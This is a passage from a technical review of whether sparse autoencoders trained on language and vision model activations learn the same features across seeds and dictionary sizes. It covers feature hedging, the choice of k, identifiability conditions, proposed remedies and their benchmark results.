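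Song and colleagues did find many near-duplicates. When they ranked latents by similarity to their closest true feature, the similarity stayed high well past rank 80. Two latents that each have a cosine of 0.95 with the same feature, but differ from it in unrelated directions, have a cosine of about 0.90 with each other. As a rough estimate, if 80 pairs matched at 0.90, the other 80 pairs, made up of spare latents, would have to average about 0.64 to bring the overall average down to 0.77. Much of the disagreement in this case therefore concerns spare latents, and a user who needs only one good latent per feature would lose little.

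The shortage is more serious than a recovery score of 0.75 suggests. If the inputs had 20 dimensions, as in closely related runs in the same paper, a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.67 with the closest of 800 features, and two sets of 80 random atoms would score roughly 0.5 against each other. The trained dictionaries scored only slightly better than random on both measures.

Agreement can also change while recovery stays the same. In one series, Song and colleagues kept 800 features and 80 latents but divided the features into groups, so that each input contained features from only one group. Increasing the number of groups from 1 to 100 raised agreement from 0.62 to 0.67, while recovery stayed near 0.74. PW-MCC therefore can't substitute for recovery when comparing datasets with different structure.

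### Common concepts get more than their share

Concepts in real text differ greatly in frequency. To imitate this, Song and colleagues made ten groups of 80 features and chose a group for each input with a probability proportional to 1/rank, so the first group was ten times as common as the tenth. An SAE with m = 80 latents divided them among the groups roughly according to

Dᵢ ≈ m · pᵢ^β / Σⱼ pⱼ^β

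where Dᵢ is the number of latents paired with features of group i and pᵢ is the probability of that group. If β were 1, each group would get latents in proportion to its frequency. The fitted value was about 1.34, which favours common groups. By this formula, the first group accounts for 34% of the inputs but gets 45% of the latents, or 36 of them. The tenth accounts for 3.4% of the inputs and gets fewer than two latents.

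Even the first group has too few latents here, with 36 for 80 features. But if the same formula held for an SAE with 400 latents, the first group would get about 180, the second about 71 and the tenth about 8. That SAE would have half as many latents as features overall, but more than twice as many latents as features in the first group, which is the most common. Adding latents could then produce more duplicates of common features while most rare ones are still missing.

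The exponent depends partly on how one assigns latents to groups. It comes from pairing atoms one-to-one with true features. When Song and colleagues instead looked at which groups made each latent fire, the preference for common groups was weaker.

Having too few latents for rare features seems to lower agreement between runs more than having too many for common ones. In language models, the most common features match best between runs, whereas they should match worst if duplicate latents were the main cause of disagreement. In a larger simulation with 400,000 features, common latents also matched better than rare ones, clearly with 1,000 or 10,000 latents but only weakly with 80 or 160.

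### Hedging: one latent for two correlated features

The three features at the start never occurred together. When features are correlated, having too few latents can make every run learn the same wrong feature. Suppose feature a occurs alone in 20% of inputs and together with a perpendicular feature b in another 5%, and the remaining inputs are zero. With a single latent, an atom equal to a gives a mean squared error of 0.050, all of it from the missing b. Tilting the atom to a + 0.24b, rescaled to length 1, lowers the error to 0.038. No other single atom gives a lower error, so every successful run learns this mixture.

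In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE on data with these frequencies and found a latent about a quarter as similar to b as to a. They call this effect hedging. Reconstruction error causes it, and raising the L1 penalty doesn't remove it here because adding b to the latent doesn't make the latent fire more often. When b was less likely to appear with a than without it, the latent included a negative amount of b instead.

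A second latent doesn't necessarily help. With an L1 penalty, the absorbed solution described earlier, in which one atom is a and the other points along a + b, has the lowest loss for this kind of data. The smaller SAE mixes some of b into a, the larger one mixes a into b, and neither has an atom for b alone. Hedging gets worse as an SAE gets narrower, and absorption gets worse as it gets wider. For features that are merely correlated, without one requiring the other, Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE with enough latents learned both correctly.

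To measure hedging in a language model, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old atoms had been hedging, they should lose some of the directions that the new latents cover. The researchers compared the old atoms with those of a copy trained for the same time without new latents, and subtracted the overlap expected from random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much stronger at 4,096 latents and below. It weakened as the dictionary grew but was still present at 65,536 latents, the largest size they tested.

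In one case, the researchers added a single latent, which came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in these links. This fits hedging well, though it is one example and they chose the latent that had changed most.

### When k is wrong

An SAE with the right number of latents can still mix features if it uses too few at a time. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested this with five perpendicular features, two of them active on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with k = 2 learned all five perfectly. They then started another SAE at the correct dictionary and trained it with k = 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents per input across a batch. The latents for the other four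 features each took on some of the feature they tended to occur with. Since training had started at the correct dictionary, the loss itself must have favoured the mixture.

A larger test, with 50 features and an average of 11 active, shows the size of that advantage. At k = 5, the correct dictionary had a squared error of 4.88, while the trained one had an error of 2.73, even though its atoms badly mixed the features. Ranking SAEs by reconstruction at a fixed sparsity would have placed the correct one below the trained one. At k = 18, the SAE also learned some mixtures, but many latents were still correct, whereas at k = 5 none were.

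Correcting k during training worked only when k started too high. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started at k = 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the SAE learned the true features. When they started at k = 2 and raised it to 11, many latents remained wrong. The mixtures of features learned while k was too low were probably a local optimum once k was correct, so optimisation failed to undo errors that the biased objective had caused earlier.

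In Song and colleagues' simulation, setting k too low also did more harm than setting it too high, and they suggest choosing k about 1.2 to 1.5 times the suspected true value when in doubt. However, their inputs had eight active features in only eight dimensions, twice as many as the uniqueness theorem allows, and random atoms would already score around 0.7.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating the right k on real activations from the average absolute cosine similarity between the atoms of a single dictionary. Atoms that share mixed-in features point in more similar directions, so the average should be lowest near the right k, as it was in their simulations. For BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the minimum was around k = 200. Classifiers that predicted labelled concepts from a few latents also worked best near that value.

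This conflicts with choosing k by agreement between runs. For TopK SAEs on the same layer, agreement was highest at k = 80. If the correct value is closer to 200, runs at k = 80 are converging on mixtures of features. The evidence for 200 is indirect, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say their measure is better at ruling out values that are far too low than at finding the exact optimum.

The right k also depends on the number of latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE 25 latents for the 50 features, the best k fell from 11 to about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. Hedging still distorted the atoms at that k. In Gemma, a k of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others, so there may be no single k that suits a whole dictionary.

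### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Bricken and colleagues found that a larger SAE can split one latent from a smaller SAE into several more specific ones, a pattern called feature splitting. One latent for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, became three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. The choice of size therefore matters more than it would if larger SAEs only added features that smaller ones missed.

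Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, studied eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete and its features cannot be broken down further. They tested completeness by stitching, which means moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error.

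Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Adding a latent whose best cosine similarity was below 0.7 to the smaller SAE usually reduced its reconstruction error, and adding all such latents reduced it by almost 10%, so the smaller SAE had missed some information altogether.

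Adding a latent from the larger SAE usually increased the error if its cosine similarity to a latent in the smaller SAE was above 0.7, because the stitched SAE then represented the same thing twice. The researchers instead used these latents to replace the similar ones in the smaller SAE. By alternating additions and replacements, they gradually expanded it from 768 latents to 12,288. For two Gemma SAEs, the useful threshold was 0.4, so the similarity that separates new information from old varies between models.

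Dictionary size mattered more than the training run in this experiment. Between SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart with similarity above 0.7, but about 57% of the latents in the 1,536-latent SAE had one in the 768-latent SAE. A researcher who retrained at only one size would have found the features highly reproducible and missed the effect of size.

Some latents in larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, which splitting alone doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three shapes, each in one of three colours. Six latents can represent every input with two active, one for the colour and one for the shape. Nine latents can represent each combination, such as a blue square, with only one active. If colour and shape are perpendicular directions of length 1, using one combination latent instead of two separate ones reduces the L1 penalty from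 2 to 1.41. An SAE with seven latents could have the basic six plus one combination, and if all combinations are equally common, the loss is the same whichever of the nine it learns.

To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second SAE on the atoms of the first. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and represented each of 49,152 GPT-2 atoms with about four of them. The atom for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with E. Given explanations of an atom's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right atom out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE's directions also resembled the atoms of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents.

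This is good evidence that atoms in large dictionaries share structure with those in small ones, but weaker evidence that the smaller parts are more fundamental. The meta-SAE captured only 55% of the variance of the atoms. GPT-2 might have a separate direction for Einstein that lies close to the directions for related concepts. The meta-SAE also has its own sparsity rule and size, and a different size could give different parts.

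### Whether there is a correct size

If a network has a finite number of features, the correct dictionary size is in principle that number. The simulations suggest that runs agree most at that size, so one could try many sizes and look for a peak in agreement. The retraining experiments on language models showed no such peak. The peak may be hard to see if every practical size has too many latents for common features and too few for rare ones.

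Reconstruction error can't be used to identify the right dictionary size either. In the GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues studied, the squared error fell from 2.72 to 2.22 when the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, and still fell from 1.21 to 1.14 when it grew from 49,152 to 98,304. The error falls whether the added latents represent rare features, split existing ones or combine them.

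Some concepts may have no correct number of latents. A circle of directions, for example, has no natural number of parts. Eight latents describe it coarsely and sixteen describe it more finely, and each description is accurate at its level of detail. The coloured shapes have six parts if one prefers a short list of features, or nine if one prefers short codes. In such cases, dictionary size determines the level of detail, and runs can agree at each size even though no size is the correct one.

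Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one to suit the task. In their tests, the best size for predicting a label from a single latent varied from dataset to dataset. Their advice is reasonable for building a classifier, but a claim about which features the network itself uses is safer if it holds at several sizes as well as across seeds.

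## Changing the autoencoder so that separate runs agree

Several groups have tried to make runs agree by changing more than the sparsity rule. Each change constrains something that could otherwise differ between seeds, such as the directions an atom can point in, the order of the latents or how the encoder chooses a code. These constraints may make the SAE reconstruct its input less well.

### Stable atoms with unstable codes

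PW-MCC and reappearance probability both compare atoms, but people who use an SAE mostly read its codes to see which latents fire on a given sentence. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello measure agreement between atoms and agreement between codes separately. They pair the atoms of two runs, renumber one run's latents to match, and compare the codes for the same input. The code overlap is the number of latents active in both codes divided by the number active in at least one. If each code has 40 active latents and 20 of them match, the overlap is 20/60 ≈ 0.33. Two random sets of 40 latents out of 4,096 would have an overlap of about 0.005.

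They prove that a perfectly stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. For any k of at least 2, they construct a dictionary for which every encoder has an alternative that also uses at most k latents and reconstructs every input equally well, but activates different latents on some inputs.

The construction places four atoms in one plane, for example

(1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8).

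The input (2.2, 2.0) is 2.2 times the first atom plus 2.0 times the second, but it is also 2 times the third plus 1 times the fourth. Suppose two runs have the same dictionary, but one run's encoder uses the first pair of atoms and the other's uses the second pair. Their errors are equal, but their codes for this input have no latents in common.

The proof shows only that such dictionaries exist. All the atoms in its dictionary lie in a k-dimensional subspace. With k = 40, the dictionary could only build vectors within a 40-dimensional subspace of Pythia-160M's 768-dimensional activation space, so training would be unlikely to produce it. The paper's experiments are better evidence that the problem occurs in practice.

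### Restricted isometry

A property from the theory of sparse signals rules out this ambiguity. A dictionary D has the restricted isometry property if, for some δ below 1,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse code z. In words, turning a sparse code into a vector roughly preserves its length. This fails if a few atoms nearly cancel out. For two atoms with a cosine of 0.9, the code (1, −1) has a squared length of 2 but builds a vector with a squared length of only 0.2, so δ is at least 0.9.

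If two k-sparse codes build nearly the same vector, the difference between the codes builds a very short vector. If the property holds for codes with up to 2k active latents, this difference must itself be small, so the two codes are nearly the same.

Checking every set of 2k atoms is infeasible, so Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for the latents active on either of two inputs that actually occur. This requirement is a graded version of Garfinkle and Hillar's weaker condition, so a dictionary can meet it even if some of its atoms are dependent.

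To measure how far a set S of atoms is from this ideal, they use

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σᵢ (λᵢ − 1)²

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of dot products between the atoms. If the atoms are perpendicular, every eigenvalue is 1, and if they are linearly dependent, at least one is 0. For atoms of length 1, R is also the sum of an atom's squared cosines with the other atoms in S, averaged over S. Two atoms with a cosine of 0.9 give 0.81. For 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the expected value is 79/768 ≈ 0.10.

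A low R doesn't prove that the condition holds, because a single eigenvalue of 0 among 80 breaks the condition but adds only 0.0125 to R. To save computation, the researchers also calculate R from one input at a time, using the 2k latents with the largest values before the encoder discards any.

### When atoms and codes both agree

The paper's main theorem applies to two SAEs that both meet the relaxed condition, have a small enough error on almost every input and produce sufficiently varied codes. Their atoms and codes are then the same except for order, sign and differences that shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. The variety condition requires, among other things, that for each latent there be a pair of inputs that share that latent and no other.

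As in Hillar and Sommer's proof, the inputs that activate the same k latents define a flat k-dimensional patch, and the atoms lie where patches meet. Nelson and colleagues show that two sufficiently accurate SAEs must have nearly the same patches, and so nearly the same atoms and codes.

Even when the atoms are perpendicular and the codes are as varied as possible, the proof applies only if the error is below 1/(24√k) of the input's length, or 0.7% for k = 40. The most accurate SAE for Pythia-160M in the paper has a typical error of about 38%.

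After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues formalised its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They found that one assumption was too weak. The proof needs k sufficiently different inputs that all activate the same latents within each of the two SAEs, but the assumption guaranteed this for only one SAE. They replaced it with a stronger assumption, under which the result still holds. The Lean version covers the main steps of the corrected proof, but not the step that derives the required inputs from the new assumption.

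Two runs can meet every condition of the theorem and still agree on the wrong atoms, because the conditions apply to the codes that the SAEs learn, not to the true features. In the earlier example, b occurs only with a. If each of the two kinds of input varies only in overall strength, the merged dictionary {a, (a + b)/√2} meets all the conditions with k = 1, while the true dictionary {a, b} fails them because b is never active without a.

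### Signed codes, a regulariser and a multi-step encoder

Nelson and colleagues make three changes to a TopK SAE, one at a time. First, they let latents take negative values and keep the k values with the largest magnitude. Ordinary SAEs often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms because their latents cannot be negative. One signed latent can replace such a pair, so there is no longer a choice of how to divide a direction between two latents.

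They then add the regulariser R to the loss with a weight of 0.1. R pushes apart the atoms that respond most strongly to the same input, which removes dictionaries that allow several nearly equivalent codes.

Finally, they replace the single-pass encoder with one that revises its code five times:

new z = AbsTopK(Sz + W(x − b))

Here W is the usual encoder matrix, b is a bias, AbsTopK is the signed version of TopK, and S is a learned matrix that lets active latents suppress their neighbours, as in Olshausen and Field's method. Suppose two atoms have a cosine of 0.5, the input equals the first atom, and k is 2. If the encoder rows equal the atoms, a single pass gives latent values of 1 and 0.5. If S subtracts half of each latent's value from the other, the values after five passes are 1 and 0.03, close to the correct 1 and 0.

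In the simulations, each input combines features from a list of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. The last column of the table shows the results when orthogonal matching pursuit replaces the SAE's encoder. This slower method adds one atom at a time, always the one that best fits the part of the input not yet reconstructed, and recalculates the values of all the chosen atoms after each step.

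| SAE | Squared error | PW-MCC | Code overlap | Code overlap with matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Signed codes | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Signed codes and regulariser | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| All three changes | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

In the second row, the dictionaries of the two runs are nearly the same, but their codes overlap by less than half. Matching pursuit produces almost the same codes from these two dictionaries, so the single-pass encoder causes the mismatch. The multi-step encoder removes it with a typical error of about 3%, several times the theorem's limit, so that limit is stricter than these data require.

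The regulariser makes no difference here because R is already 0.106 without it, about the value for random atoms. When the true features form clusters and therefore overlap more, the regulariser lowers R from 0.229 to 0.095 and raises the code overlap from 0.393 to 0.497. The multi-step encoder then raises the code overlap to 0.873.

The rise from 0.113 to 0.997 makes ordinary TopK look weaker than it is. As in Song and colleagues' simulations, the features can be positive or negative, so an SAE whose latents can't be negative has too few of them to represent every feature.

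### The same changes on real activations

Nelson and colleagues also trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and k = 40 on layer 12 of Pythia-160M and on DINOv2. Here the multi-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but also the lowest agreement between runs.

| SAE | Pythia error | Pythia PW-MCC | Pythia code overlap | DINOv2 error | DINOv2 PW-MCC | DINOv2 code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
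| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| Signed codes | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| Signed codes and regulariser | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| All three changes | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

On Pythia, an overlap of 0.398 means that about 23 of the 40 active latents correspond. Signed codes raise this to about 31 but slightly increase the error, and with all three changes the number is about 22. No version in the table improves on TopK in both error and code overlap, or in both error and PW-MCC, despite the claim of lower error and better stability in the paper's abstract. The full set of changes does better on a measure that gives more weight to strong latents. On Pythia, the difference between matched codes falls from 0.49 of a code's average length with TopK to 0.30 with all three changes, so the runs differ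 mainly in their weak latents.

Matching pursuit also does worse on real activations. With the signed dictionaries for Pythia, its code overlap is only 0.398, against 0.631 for the SAE's own encoder. In the simulation, each input has an exact sparse code, which a better search is more likely to find, but Pythia's activations have no exact code with 40 of the learned atoms. Many codes probably fit an input about equally well, and tiny differences between the two dictionaries may determine which one a more thorough search finds. A simple encoder can be less accurate and still produce the same code in both runs.

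Nelson and colleagues attribute the multi-step encoder's poor agreement between runs to optimisation, because its low error shows that it is expressive enough. A better encoder may also make dictionaries of densely overlapping atoms usable, which could create more solutions that are almost equally good. Longer training should bring the runs closer together if optimisation is the cause, but not if the cause is the number of almost equally good solutions.

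The paper estimates that the multi-step encoder adds 10–15% to training time, although its example of about five hours instead of four is a 25% increase. Memory could be a bigger problem for large dictionaries. If S is a full matrix, it has one entry for every pair of latents. That is about 17 million entries for 4,096 latents, but about 17 billion for the 131,072 latents of Paulo and Belrose's Llama SAEs, which is more than the number of parameters in the language model.

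Brzozowski and Chung make a smaller change to the encoder. They found that the dot product of a latent's encoder row and decoder column is usually close to 0 or 1, and that latents with a product near 0 tend to be uninterpretable. Their method, aligned training, forces the product to be exactly 1 for every latent, without adding parameters. They report better reconstruction, almost no dead latents and more consistent features across seeds. The constraint fixes only the encoder row's component along the decoder column, so the method probably helps by preventing mismatched rows and columns rather than by making the encoder unique.

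### Keeping atoms close to the data

An atom in an ordinary SAE can point anywhere, including directions far from any activation. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires every atom to lie in the convex hull of the data, which means it must be a weighted average of data points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. A relaxed version allows atoms to fall slightly outside the hull.

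In the quadrant example, this constraint removes the tie that TopK leaves. Atoms at −15° and 105° are no longer possible, because no average of points in the quadrant lies outside it. Only atoms at 0° and 90° still reconstruct every input exactly. The constraint doesn't remove the tie on the evenly filled circle, since averages of its points can lie in any direction.

It can also exclude the correct answer. If b occurs only with a, so that the inputs are a and a + b, every weighted average of the inputs contains a full unit of a. Without biases, the strict version therefore can't learn b.

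Fel and colleagues tested the method on image models. Over four runs of an ordinary TopK SAE on DINOv2, the average matched cosine was about 0.5. For example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had a cosine of only 0.58 with its closest counterpart in another. They report that archetypal SAEs are about as stable as older dictionary-learning methods, and that the relaxed version reconstructs its inputs as well as the best ordinary SAEs. They also report that the relaxed version does better on two tests of their own: recovering the directions an image classifier uses and separating artificial mixtures of images.

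The constraint may explain less of the agreement than these results suggest, since the ablation study discussed earlier traced the perfect agreement of archetypal runs to their shared starting dictionary. The TopK baseline's agreement also depends heavily on how it is trained. Nelson and colleagues measured a PW-MCC of 0.836 for TopK on DINOv2, far above 0.5, using training that included an auxiliary loss to reduce dead latents. A poorly trained baseline can make a remedy look more effective, though the two studies' SAEs may also differ in other ways.

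On text, Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs and left them out of their comparison.

### Putting the latents in order

Reordering latents is harmless in itself, but a loss that treats each position differently can also affect which dictionary the SAE learns. Wang and colleagues train ordered SAEs to reconstruct the input from only the first latent, from the first two, and so on up to the full list, minimising a weighted average of the errors. Matryoshka SAEs do this for only a handful of group sizes.

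Principal component analysis has the same structure. Suppose the data have variance 4 along one axis and 1 along the other. Any two perpendicular atoms reconstruct them perfectly. If the first atom also has to do as well as possible alone, and lies at an angle θ to the first axis, it leaves an error of

4 sin² θ + cos² θ

This is smallest at θ = 0, so the first atom must lie along the axis with the greater variance.

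Wang and colleagues state a theorem that, for sparse data whose true dictionary meets the spark condition, every solution with the lowest loss recovers the true features in order of how often they occur. The theorem needs a further condition, because the loss depends on the features' variance, not just their frequency. For example, suppose two perpendicular features never occur together, and the first occurs in 60% of inputs with strength 1 while the second occurs in 40% with strength 2. When only one latent is available, using it for the more common feature leaves an error of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, while using it for the rarer feature leaves an error of 0.6. The solution with the lowest loss therefore puts the rarer feature first.

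In the simulation with 100 features, ordered SAEs scored 0.81 for matching the true atoms but only 0.66 for matching each other. The ordered loss was only part of the method, because training also started with a large k, lowered it gradually, and froze latents one after another. In a second simulation based on Song and colleagues' data, ordered SAEs were about as consistent as ordinary ones and had a higher reconstruction error.

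When ordered SAEs with 4,096 latents were trained on Gemma 2 2B, matched latents appeared in similar positions across runs, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8. The early latents also matched better than those of Matryoshka SAEs with randomly chosen group sizes. This advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents, and over the whole dictionary the ordered SAEs matched less well than the Matryoshka ones. On the smaller Pythia-70M, they fell behind after about 128 latents. Ordering therefore seems to concentrate agreement in the early latents more than it increases agreement overall. Ordered SAEs also reconstructed Gemma's activations slightly less well and took more computation to train.

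One of Wang and colleagues' higher scores may reflect a lack of learning. When two ordered SAEs started from the same seed but trained on different text collections, their average match was 0.8 and the order of their latents agreed almost perfectly. The researchers suspect that the later latents had barely moved from their starting weights.

### Training runs to agree

An earlier paper, *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (Marks, Paren and colleagues, 2024), trains several SAEs side by side and penalises them for differing. The penalty is proportional to 1 minus the average cosine similarity between each atom and its closest match in another SAE. The method also restarts a run if too many of its latents are inactive early in training.

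The motivation came from data with 512 known features in 256 dimensions. In two ordinary SAEs, latents that were more similar across runs also tended to be closer to a true feature, with a correlation of 0.625. But about 15 latents per SAE, which rarely fired, agreed well across runs and matched no true feature. Some random starts produced only about five of these latents, and choosing such starts raised the correlation to 0.668. Adding the penalty as well eliminated these latents, and the SAEs recovered more of the true features.

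Marks and colleagues report that the penalty lowered reconstruction loss on GPT-2 by up to 21% compared with training the SAEs separately. They trained the SAEs on only 2 million tokens, though, so the penalty may mainly speed up early learning.

If the loss rewards agreement between the runs in a group, their agreement is weak evidence that the features are real. A fairer test would be to train two groups independently and compare an SAE from one with an SAE from the other.

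### Changing what counts as a large error

Another remedy targets directions in which the activations vary little. If one direction has variance 100 and another has variance 1, ignoring the second costs an ordinary SAE only about 1% of the total variance, so the data barely determine what its atoms do there. Gerasimov and colleagues replace the squared error with

rᵀ(Σ + λI)^(−α) r

where r is the reconstruction error, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and λ is a small constant for numerical stability. At α = 0 this is the ordinary loss. At α = 1 both directions count about equally. Raising α reduced the share of unstable features in TopK SAEs, but explained variance fell substantially. That is the expected cost, since the SAE spends part of its capacity on directions that contribute little to the total.

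### Combining several runs

Researchers can train several SAEs and combine them instead of trying to make one run reproducible. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) proposes two ways to do this. Bagging joins the latents of independently trained SAEs into one large dictionary, and boosting trains each new SAE on what the earlier ones failed to reconstruct.

Joining runs makes the result depend less on which features any one run happened to find. If a feature appears in half of all runs, an ensemble of eight will contain it 99.6% of the time, but a feature that appears in 5% of runs will still be missing from two thirds of such ensembles. The joined dictionary is also larger and repeats many features. If two SAEs with 16,384 latents each share three quarters of their features, as on GPT-2, their combined dictionary has 32,768 latents, including about 12,000 near-duplicates.

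Gerasimov and colleagues remove duplicates by going through the atoms of all the source runs and adding an atom to a pool only if its cosine similarity with every atom already in the pool is below 0.7. They then estimate how often each pooled atom reappears across the source runs, build a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappear most often, and train it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

This SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. A modest number of source runs was enough to achieve this. An SAE built from the least reproducible atoms did worse than one trained from random weights for the same short time. In the researchers' comparison, changing the architecture or the loss improved stability but reduced explained variance. Pooling avoided most of that reduction, but it requires training many SAEs to obtain one.

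The brief training also undid some of the gain. In one example, every selected atom had reappeared in at least about 30% of runs before this training, but some then moved to directions that reappeared less often. The ordinary loss therefore pulls some atoms away from the reproducible dictionary, presumably because this improves reconstruction. Two million tokens is only 0.2% of the study's usual training length, so longer training might bring back more of the instability. One could test this by building two pools from separate sets of seeds, training both for longer and comparing them.

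### Agreement by convention

In principal component analysis, a constraint can make separate analyses agree without finding the causes of the data. If two independent causes have equal variance and act along a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), the first principal component is (0.89, 0.45), halfway between them, and the second is (0.45, −0.89). Every analysis of enough data gives these components, up to sign. But neither component is a cause, however much data is used, because principal components have to be perpendicular and a and b are not.

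Some constraints on SAEs carry a similar risk. In an ordered SAE, each short prefix has to work like a narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs tend to mix correlated features. The regulariser used by Nelson and colleagues favours nearly perpendicular atoms. If seven atoms for the days of the week lie evenly on a circle, each atom's squared cosines with the other six add up to 2.5, compared with 0.10 for an atom in a random set of 80. Whenever several of these atoms respond strongly to the same input, the regulariser pushes them apart, even though the circle is a real structure in the model.

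Agreement between runs is weak evidence for a feature if the runs would also have agreed on a wrong one. Ordinary runs from different seeds can disagree in many ways, so a feature that appears in many of them probably reflects something in the data or the objective, as Marks and colleagues' correlation of 0.625 suggests. SAEs with atoms frozen at the same random directions would agree perfectly without having learned any of those directions. Nelson and colleagues likewise say that meeting their condition doesn't show that an SAE has recovered the true features. A constraint adds evidence only if we have independent reasons to think the true features satisfy it.

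### Whether the remedies improve practical use

More reproducible SAEs might still be better tools, even if their features aren't the true ones. SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, allows a partial check. Nelson and colleagues ran four of its tests on their SAEs for Pythia-160M:

- Model loss: how well Pythia predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations (lower is better).
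- Sparse probing: how accurately a few latents predict labelled concepts.
- Spurious correlation removal: how well switching off latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue.
- Targeted perturbation: how selectively switching off a concept's latents affects the classifier for that concept and leaves others alone.

| SAE | Model loss | Sparse probing | Spurious correlation removal | Targeted perturbation |
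|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 3.974 | 0.909 | 0.381 | 0.043 |
| Signed codes | 4.004 | 0.906 | 0.330 | 0.031 |
| Signed codes and regulariser | 4.003 | 0.907 | 0.348 | 0.043 |
| All three changes | 3.906 | 0.908 | 0.293 | 0.044 |

The SAEs with signed codes agreed most between runs but had the worst score on three of the four tests. The version with all three changes agreed least and had the lowest model loss, which fits its better reconstruction. Nelson and colleagues point out that spurious correlation removal may favour TopK, because setting a latent to zero clearly means "absent" only if the latent can't be negative.

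The pooled dictionary of Gerasimov and colleagues had mixed results on the same kinds of test. The score for sparse probing with a single latent rose from 0.656 to 0.673, and the average score for automatic explanations rose from 0.818 to 0.850. But the score for spurious correlation removal fell from 0.269 to 0.258, and the score for targeted perturbation fell from 0.107 to 0.090. The rise in explanation scores is unsurprising, since reproducible features already had better explanations in the original runs.

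These tests measure the average performance of one SAE at a time, so they can't detect the main practical benefit of reproducibility, which is that a second researcher who retrains the SAE can find the same latent and check a claim about it.
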